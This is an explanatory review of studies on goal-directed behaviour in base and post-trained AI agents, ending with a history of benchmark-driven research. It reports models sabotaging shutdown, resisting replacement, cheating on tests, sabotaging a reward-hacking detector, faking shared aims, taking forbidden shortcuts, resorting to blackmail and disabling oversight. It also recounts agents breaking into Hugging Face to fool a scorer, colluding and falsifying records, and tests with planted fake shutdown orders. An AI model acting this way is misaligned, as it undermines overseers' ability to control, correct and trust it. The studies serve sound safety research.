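Until recently, researchers rarely tested base models as agents, because a base model has not learned to follow instructions or use a chat format. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by presenting the whole task as a document to continue, a log in which thoughts, commands and the computer's replies alternate. The base model writes the next thought and command, and a scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the log. The log already contains the first three steps of a run by an instruction-tuned model, which show the format and may point to useful files but do not reveal the solution. If the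 base model repeats itself or tries to finish before changing anything, the scaffold adds one short hint.

Qin and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in software projects, to compare two base models with their post-trained versions. All figures are percentages of runs:

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
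|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Runs tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Revises the code after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submits its work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Produces no change at all | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base models repaired more than a third of the faults without any post-training, but they were much worse at revising their code and submitting it. Both repaired more faults than they submitted, so in some runs they must have fixed the fault without declaring the work done. A system that chose its actions to repair the fault would have more reason to stop after succeeding than one that was continuing a log. Post-training roughly doubled how often the models changed their code after a failed test, which is close to "adjusting when circumstances change" in the definition of goal-directed behaviour.

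The size of these gains is uncertain because the post-trained models worked in the ordinary version of the scaffold, without the borrowed first steps or the hints. Qin and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive. Scaffolds can make a large difference to scores. Another base model, Qwen3.5-9B, repaired 21.9% of the faults in one adapted scaffold and 33.0% in another, a gap of 11 points, compared with the 15 points that post-training appears to have added to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score. SWE-bench Verified is also flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI reported faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, and signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The absolute scores mean little, so only the contrasts within the study are informative.

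Qin and colleagues also tested nine saved versions of their own model, taken from five stages of next-token training. By the end of the second stage, 97% of the model's tool calls were valid, but it repaired only 10.2% of the faults. In the third stage, its developers added records resembling agents' work and lengthened the training passages. The repair rate rose to 27.3%, and the model edited and tested code far more often. Both changes were made at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The last two stages raised the repair rate to 30.7%. The whole gain came from training the model to predict text, which never rewarded it for a successful repair.

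### Many attempts and the sharpening hypothesis

If base models can already do some of this work, reinforcement learning may mainly make them do it more reliably. According to the sharpening hypothesis, it raises the probability of successful behaviour that the base model already produces occasionally, and adds little that is new. Researchers test this by counting a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

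pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a set on any attempt, and that after reinforcement learning it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, the base model solves 10% of the tasks and the trained model solves 50%. The base model solves 52% with seven attempts and 97% with 32, while the trained model still solves 50%.

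Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found a similar pattern in real agents. They compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks that require several rounds of tool use. The contrast was sharp for Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With 128 attempts per task, the base model solved over 85% of the tasks at least once, against 56% for the post-trained version:

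| Result over 128 attempts | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeds | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeds | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training led the model to solve a quarter of the tasks on every attempt, but the share of tasks it never solved more than tripled. Oh and colleagues connect this with evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever approaches a model already favours, including wrong ones. The advantage of post-training disappeared after fewer attempts in larger models. On WebShop, the base version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma matched the post-trained version after about three attempts, while the base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had not done so after 128.

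Oh and colleagues measure how much each version of a model gains from further attempts, relative to its failure rate on a single attempt. The "sharpening tax" is the base model's figure minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. A positive tax means that extra attempts helped the base model more, but not necessarily that it solved more tasks.

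These comparisons also ran the base and post-trained models in different scaffolds. The base models had a simple scaffold with tolerant rules for reading their tool calls, which on one benchmark raised the share of tasks they solved within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. The same scaffold made the post-trained models worse, so they ran in each benchmark's standard one. The researchers also switched off the post-trained models' separate reasoning mode. The results show that the base models were capable of many successful runs, but the exact point where the curves cross depends on such choices.

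The first attempt also usually matters most when an agent acts in the world. Giving a base model 128 attempts helps only if someone can recognise the successful one and the other 127 do no harm. An agent that sends emails or moves money can't rely on repeated attempts, because the failed ones may do harm. Even if reinforcement learning only makes a base model's existing behaviours more likely, it can turn a sequence of actions that the model produces once in a hundred runs into one that it produces reliably, whether that sequence is useful or harmful.

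Oh and colleagues also found that the narrowing is partly avoidable. During reinforcement learning, they made the model's attempts more random on hard tasks and less random on easy ones. In two environments, the resulting models did better on a single attempt and solved more tasks over many attempts than models trained with fixed randomness. The narrowing therefore depends on how attempts are sampled during training as well as on the reward.

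### When reinforcement learning adds something new

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no general answer because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves a task completely within a feasible number of attempts, and can carry out each necessary step separately, reinforcement learning can amplify the solutions. If it can do the steps but never combines them, the problem is one of composition. If it cannot do the steps, it first needs other training.

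The sharpening hypothesis can fail when models learn to combine skills. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models first learned two functions, f and g, separately, without examples that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to compute f(g(x)), and the skill carried over to new settings. The models had learned to do something their base versions did not, although they built the new skill from parts the base versions already had.

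Learning of this kind requires an occasional success. In the policy-gradient update described earlier, a return of zero leaves the parameters unchanged. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have only a 1% chance of including a solution. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some saved versions could perform every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions was enough for reinforcement learning to work.

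This limits what one can infer from either result. A behaviour observed only after reinforcement learning may have occurred rarely in the base model, and reinforcement learning may produce a behaviour never seen in tests of the base model by combining behaviours the model already had.

### Further training on long tasks

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, met the same difficulty in practice when they set out to train Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks. The tasks, such as building a report from several spreadsheets, usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The model succeeded too rarely to learn much from a pass-or-fail reward, so they fine-tuned it on 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, before beginning reinforcement learning.

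The researchers also gave partial credit. The reward was the fraction of the task's requirements that the finished work met. Runs that met fewer than half received a minimum reward. A run that made six tool calls, used several different tools and ended normally earned at least 0.40 even if it achieved nothing. An earlier version of the training also rewarded partial runs, but the researchers abandoned it because the model learned to produce beginnings that scored well instead of completing the task.

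The trained model also improved on tasks it had not practised:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (varied tool use) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

None of the training tasks involved software engineering, so the gains on the last two benchmarks suggest that the model learned something more general than how to use office programs. Mehta and colleagues compared 731 pairs of runs on SWE-Bench Pro. The trained model inspected files about as often as before but reread less, and its repairs added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%, although the reward had no separate term for testing.

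The trained version also seemed better at keeping to the overall goal while fixing a smaller problem. In one scheduling task, the instructions allowed only courses at a certain level. The untrained version identified this rule, broke it while correcting the number of credits, and then declared the schedule valid. In a software task, an old test could pass only if the code kept a behaviour that the instructions said to remove. The untrained version restored the behaviour to pass the test, while the trained version identified the test as out of date. These examples come from an exploratory search in which another language model looked for differences between pairs of attempts where only the trained version had succeeded, and the researchers checked its reports. The examples show more about how the trained version succeeded than about how often it did.

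The study cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The "before" model was the publicly released version, which already worked in a chat format and wrote out its reasoning, so it was not a base model in the sense used here. Some of the new behaviours, including the testing, may come from imitating Kimi K2.6. Mehta and colleagues, who work at the training-data company Surge AI, ran the full training only once and do not claim statistical significance. They do document that the model pursued assigned goals more steadily after training on long tasks.

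### What models say they want

The easiest way to find out whether a model prefers some outcomes to others is to ask it. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, some of them about power, resources and survival. They tested models of different sizes and with different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Larger models more often endorsed instrumental subgoals such as acquiring resources and protecting their current goals from change. Base models gave such answers even without training on human feedback. With more reinforcement learning, models stated a stronger desire not to be shut down.

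The result is evidence against the simple view that reward training puts such statements into an otherwise neutral predictor. But the base model may only be predicting what an AI character would say, and much of the writing about AI describes machines that want to survive. The answer also costs the model nothing, and it may have no connection with what the model does when it has tools. (The next section discusses tests in which models face an actual shutdown.)

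*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters that were pretrained on collections of text that differed in how they portrayed AI. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models give misaligned answers more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the difference but did not remove it. The training objective was the same in every case, so the change came entirely from the text. The study measured only answers to questions, though, and the models are small by current standards.

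### How cheating on one task can spread

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's behaviour well beyond what it rewards. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through additional documents or in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training in which the cheats worked, and the model learned to use them.

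The model also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had not trained it to. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary training from human feedback then made its answers in conversation look well behaved, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

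In a variation on the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. Both versions used the same reward and reinforced the same cheats, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference. A likely explanation is that pretraining on text had linked unauthorised cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so reinforcing the cheating strengthened the rest.

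The experiment shows that such spreading can happen, but it does not show how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and told the model about them. Sabotage in 12% of runs also does not establish that the model has a lasting goal, since a model that had come to act like an untrustworthy character would produce similar results.

### Which goals models choose

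In all these experiments, someone assigned the task. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. In their game, the player picks one of six potions, tries to brew it by selecting ingredients in the right order, and learns whether the attempt worked. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and some recipes help with others. After 144 free choices, the player takes an unannounced test on all six potions and two new ones. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each of which played a text version 50 times.

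They measured the variety of the choices by their entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆)

where p₁ is the share of choices that went to the first potion, and so on. Entropy is zero for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

| Player | Entropy of choices | Correct while choosing freely | Correct in the test on the six potions |
|---|---|---|---|
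| People | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |

People tried most of the potions and learned many of the recipes without being paid to. GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and brewed it repeatedly, so it succeeded often but learned little. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, because the model kept collecting positive feedback that nobody had told it to maximise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion but usually failed to brew it. The potion it chose most often was the first on the list in every game, which looks more like a position bias than a preference for a goal.

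The pattern was fairly robust. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to reason step by step, its entropy fell further, to 0.04, while Gemini's rose to 1.70. Telling the models to act like the human participants or replacing the potions with invented words changed little. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they connected a newer model, GPT-5.4, to an online version that matched the human experiment.

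The study cannot show whether reinforcement learning narrowed the models' choices, because it does not compare any base model with its own post-trained version, and the five models differ in many ways besides their training objectives. Centaur, which its developers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, chose almost as widely as people, whereas three of the four general-purpose models kept to one option. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied its choices even more than Centaur. A model that repeats its last choice may be continuing the pattern in its prompt, which lists every earlier choice. Picking from six potions in a game that someone else designed is also very different from setting one's own goals.

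## Behaviour of trained agents in tests and in use

The model behind a commercial AI agent has already gone through pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Researchers have mainly tested whether such models take steps that nobody asked for, or that someone forbade, because those steps help complete a task. Avoiding shutdown is the standard example.

The idea of instrumental convergence is older than language models. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), a review of the evidence, traces it to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running, protect its goal from change and acquire resources. A chess program whose only goal is to win, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off during a game, even if it has no survival instinct.

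### Shutdown before the task is finished

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Chin, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied under the same conditions. The group later told the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Most resisted less, but few stopped entirely, and Grok 4 still interfered in about 90% of runs. Models also resisted more when told they would never run again.

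These results suggest that models try to preserve themselves, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, propose a simpler explanation. The user has asked for answers to the maths problems and has also asked the model to accept a shutdown that makes answering them impossible. The model may not know which request comes first. They built a similar test at Google DeepMind and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions:

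| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Any other action counted as non-compliance, even a brief look at the files, so these figures are not comparable with Palisade's. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs in each. If there are no failures in 1,000 independent runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

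The last condition is the most informative because it restored the original instructions and kept the shutdown just as final, but left no work to interrupt. A model that strongly valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist as before. Gemini's written reasoning also fits the simpler explanation. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

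However, the result depends on the exact wording of the instructions. Even in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that models may have a mild preference for survival that clear instructions override. A member of the Palisade team has since said that he and Nanda agree that the main cause is something like a drive to complete the task.

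### Requests that a model can verify

A model may also have a good reason to ignore a shutdown message, because agents read files and web pages in which an attacker could plant false orders. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at some point, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature to find out who sent it.

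The recordings came from 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 50 in Terminal-Bench 2 and 50 SWE-chat sessions with real software developers. Seven models were tested on each recording with every combination of six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2 (3.6% of trials), followed by SWE-chat (1.4%) and SWE-bench Verified (0.8%).

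Biyani and colleagues also sent the requests as plain text, with no signature to check, and collected 300 responses per model on each benchmark. In a further test they planted 32 false requests per model in data that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to carry on. The Terminal-Bench 2 results show why both kinds of test are necessary:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a false request |
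|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When a model cannot check a signature on a shutdown request, it may ignore the request only out of caution, and a model that always obeys may be easy to sabotage. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but none of those it could verify. The signature may not explain the whole difference, because in the main trials, where the model could check signatures, the instructions also named the trusted operator and listed stopping as an available action.

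Doubts about the sender cannot explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because the model had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another case, it treated a request with a notice that the model's budget was nearly exhausted as a reason to work faster. Some failures were probably mistakes about the procedure. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures for which Biyani and colleagues had a label, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

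The wording of the requests provides some further evidence for a drive to finish. Of the six messages in the main trials, models complied most often with the only one that did not tell them to stop. It said that the task had been cancelled, which removes the reason to continue. In the trials without a signature check, however, models complied most often with an order from a human overseer.

Biyani and colleagues blocked every command the models issued, so they tested how the models responded to a request but not whether the models would try to prevent one. A model that persuaded its operator never to send a request would get a perfect score. The experiments also covered only goals given in the prompt, and a model with a hidden goal from training might behave differently.

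### Shortcuts that break the rules

A model can also put its task ahead of its instructions when its own shutdown is not at stake. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and it could take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involved using an account the model had not been assigned or overriding controls that were about to shut down its machine.

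Each model attempted every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the computer's state to determine whether the model had taken the shortcut. Models took it in 86 runs (5.1%), including two that the researchers classified by hand. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these. The other eight models took the shortcut in 29 of 1,344 runs, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, never took it.

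The eight versions changed the circumstances in a controlled way. The published totals and differences imply the following counts, each out of 210 runs:

| Version | Shortcuts taken |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route open (baseline) | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with a vague policy | 14 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
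| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 37 |

When the shortcut was permitted, models took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it did not, which is good evidence that they chose it because it was useful. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the honest route raised the count from 4 to 37. Even then, the models did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. GPT-5.5, for example, reported the remaining budget shortfall and left the task unfinished.

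Of the 86 cases behind the overall rate of 5.1%, 18 occurred where the shortcut was permitted and another 14 under the vague policy, so the rate does not measure disobedience. But unclear instructions do not explain most of the other cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 and confirmed that in 83 the model took a shortcut to help with the task. In 74 of these the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the limit.

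Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when reminded of the policy. Giving them an approved way to report the obstacle also reduced this to 4 of 18. Clearer instructions helped, as they had in the maths test, but did not eliminate the behaviour. The samples are small, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests in any of the runs.

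### Recommending oneself

All these results are compatible with models that care about their tasks and are indifferent to their own survival. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a preference for staying in use. They told a model that it was the system a company was using, showed it benchmark scores for a slightly better replacement, and asked whether the company should switch. They then gave it the same scores but told it that it was the replacement. Their self-preservation rate is

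rate = scenarios in which the model favours itself in both roles / all scenarios

A model that weighed only the scores would give the same advice in both roles, and its rate would be zero.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 the highest, at 77.7%. A model answering at random would favour itself in both roles 25% of the time and its rival in both roles 25% of the time, but the models almost never favoured their rival in both. As a control, models also compared the two systems as an outsider. Their advice as the replacement generally agreed with their advice as an outsider, but the most biased models gave different advice when they played the system in use.

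The test shows that the assigned role affects a model's advice, but not that the model wants to survive. A model told that it is the current system may simply argue for that side, as a debater would. Its advice in the test also has no real consequences. One version of Qwen3-30B had a rate of 76.6%, which fell to 48.3% when it was prompted to put the company's interests before its own, and to 32.1% when it was prompted to accept replacement. A low rate may not reflect good judgement either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let weaker models replace it in a related test with real benchmark results.

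Migliarini and colleagues also tested another version of Qwen3-30B, built from the same base model but trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Its rate was 33.2%, compared with 76.6% for the other version. If such training generally created a desire to survive, one would expect the reasoning version to have the higher rate. But the gap may come from reasoning before answering and not from what the training rewarded. Switching off reasoning in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, raised its rate from 41.6% to 85.6% without changing its parameters.

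### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning.

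OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual filters against hacking switched off for the evaluation.

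Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal answers. An estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to solve by the permitted method, and agents with such tasks began looking for other ways to pass. They soon worked out the answers the program expected, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the program would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

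The instructions specified the permitted method and warned that any other would fail, so ambiguity is a poor explanation for the attack. The agents also recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Their situation resembled the blocked version of the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, except that these agents had days to work and hundreds of collaborators. When one approach failed, they tried others, which is strong behavioural evidence of goal-directedness.

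It is less clear that each agent was pursuing its own score. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the others useful information. The agents that recruited them sometimes argued that the recruits had already lost their chance of passing. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers". One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this inclination.

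Some agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned from this that nobody would score it. They add that the agents could have got the idea from the benchmark's paper or other background knowledge.

The investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. Reinforcement learning would have strengthened this behaviour if it earned the agents higher rewards, but the investigation did not establish whether it did. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. The model made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had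 deliberately deceived them, as it had itself taken part in the attack.

### Human drives, rewards and assigned goals

Yoshua Bengio attributes misconduct of this kind to both main stages of training. He thinks models may pick up human drives in pre-training, including a tendency to protect themselves and each other. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for outputs that people approve of, which he thinks inevitably leads to instrumental goals and reward hacking. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he proposed as a remedy the Scientist AI described earlier, which relies on a predictor trained without reinforcement learning.

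The break-in fits this account well, though an account with two causes can fit many different observations. The agents' search for a passing score looks like the result of rewarding success. Their loyalty to one another looks like a human drive, but it could equally come from training in collaboration. Palisade's researchers have suggested a narrower cause for the shutdown results. Chin reports that they think reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may reward models for getting around obstacles, even when this means ignoring some instructions.

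An opposing view is that such agents only serve goals that people have set. In the discussion of their post, Rajamanoharan and Nanda distinguish a model that adopts the goal in its prompt from one with an intrinsic goal that it carries across contexts. They regard the first as a dangerous tool and the second as a dangerous agent in its own right. They think the maths test provides strong evidence only of a model adopting the goal in its prompt. If they are right, developers could prevent much of the harm by clearly stating the limits on what a model may do and giving those limits priority over the task.

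A critic replied that a model can be dangerous without a lasting goal. If it concludes anew in each session that avoiding shutdown or gaining resources would help with its current task, the critic argued, it will behave in much the same way whatever the task is. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether models reliably obey limits stated in plain language. Models obeyed such limits in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test, but less reliably in the Gemini follow-up, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to get around theirs.

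A 2025 experiment by Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the view that models only serve assigned goals. Anthropic tested 16 models, each in a simulated company where an executive planned to replace it. Most of them resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared the company's priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive, poor reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up. Chin describes later work in which Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI, and the rate of blackmail in its test fell from 65% to 19%. This supports the part of Bengio's account about learning from text.

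### A comparison that would isolate the objective

None of these studies can show which training objective caused the behaviour. The models they compare went through every stage of training and differ in size, data, rewards and safety training. Any of these differences might explain why two Gemini models take more shortcuts than GPT-5.5. The situations were also often extreme. Anthropic deliberately removed the less harmful options from its blackmail scenario. When Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI systems, tested OpenAI's o1, the model tried to disable oversight in about 5% of runs with a strongly worded goal and in less than 1% without it. Such tests can show that a model is capable of misconduct, but not how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

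To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to train several copies of one base model on the same tasks, with the same tools and a similar amount of training. One copy would learn to predict the next token in records of agents' work, a second would be rewarded for completing tasks, and a third for following the official procedure whatever the result. The records for the first copy should include failures as well as successes, because training only on successful runs would also select for results, as the card-game experiment showed.

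All the copies and the original base model would then go through the same tests in the same scaffold. The tests would include shutdowns before and after a task ends, and shortcuts that are only sometimes useful. If only the copy rewarded for completing tasks took useful shortcuts more often, the reward would be the likely cause. If every copy took them equally often, the base model or the records would be the more probable source. Repeating the experiment with base models trained on different stories about AI would help isolate the effect of that text.

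Comparing such low rates requires many trials. Researchers would need almost 600 independent trials for each trained copy of a model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 5% at the usual 5% significance level. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had 168 per model. Researchers would also have to train several copies under each objective, since two training runs with the same objective can give different results.

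After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A developer could test versions of a model saved before and after each run, which would show when the behaviour appeared. To find out whether the reward caused it, the developer would then have to repeat the run with a different reward, because the original run also gave the model practice with new tasks and tools.

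## How fixed tasks and benchmarks affect which research is supported

Conferences, employers and funders use test scores to decide whose AI research to support. Some researchers argue that fixed tasks have favoured systems that do assigned work well and sharply reduced support for research on machines that explore, set their own goals or keep producing new behaviour. There is good evidence that machine learning research has narrowed, but much less evidence that scored tasks caused the narrowing or that research on autonomy lost support.

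### How a shared score became the standard

Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstruct this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using interviews with 45 people, archives and a count of published papers. From the 1960s to the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave large grants with few conditions to a small group of researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Some of its programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged progress partly by how nervous a speaker seemed. When AI products failed to do what their promoters had promised, much of the funding ended.

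In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Each team would transcribe recordings it had never heard, the team with the most correct words would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from BBN narrowly beat the only other entrant, a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon. The statistical model won decisively the next year against a larger field.

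This arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a public training dataset, competitors who all try to learn the same prediction rule from it, and a referee who scores their attempts. Researchers who had once compared results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists a public leaderboard, where anyone can see who is ahead, as one component of a modern benchmark.

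Suppose a funder receives two proposals. One is to cut a speech recogniser's error rate from 10% to 8% on a standard test, and the other is to build a robot that will keep finding new things to learn. The funder can check the speech result without being an expert. Judging the robot requires deciding whether the things it learned were worth learning, and experts may disagree about that. A funder who must justify the spending, or a reviewer who is short of time, has a reason to prefer the speech recogniser even if the robot would matter more in the long run.

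Koch and Peterson argue that once publication depends on beating the best existing score, the safest career choice is to take the leading method and improve it slightly. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a new approach also starts at a disadvantage because the established one has years of tuning and software behind it. The paper's example is neural machine translation, which researchers tried in 1997 but which began to win on benchmarks only in the following decades. It is hard to tell how much of this delay was unfair, because a neural translator running on the computers of 1997 may have translated poorly.

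### What the publication record shows

Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues, for keywords related to five approaches to AI. Papers on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) multiplied from 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level, so the other methods' share of the field shrank. For example, an approach that steadily produces 200 papers a year would fall from 10% of the field to 2% if the field grew from 2,000 papers a year to 10,000.

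Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets researchers use. They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue, and compared 133 communities working on tasks such as image generation or face recognition. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n² × average use)

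where xᵢ is the number of times the community used dataset i and n is the number of datasets. They multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means that researchers use all the datasets equally, and a score of 1 that they use only one.

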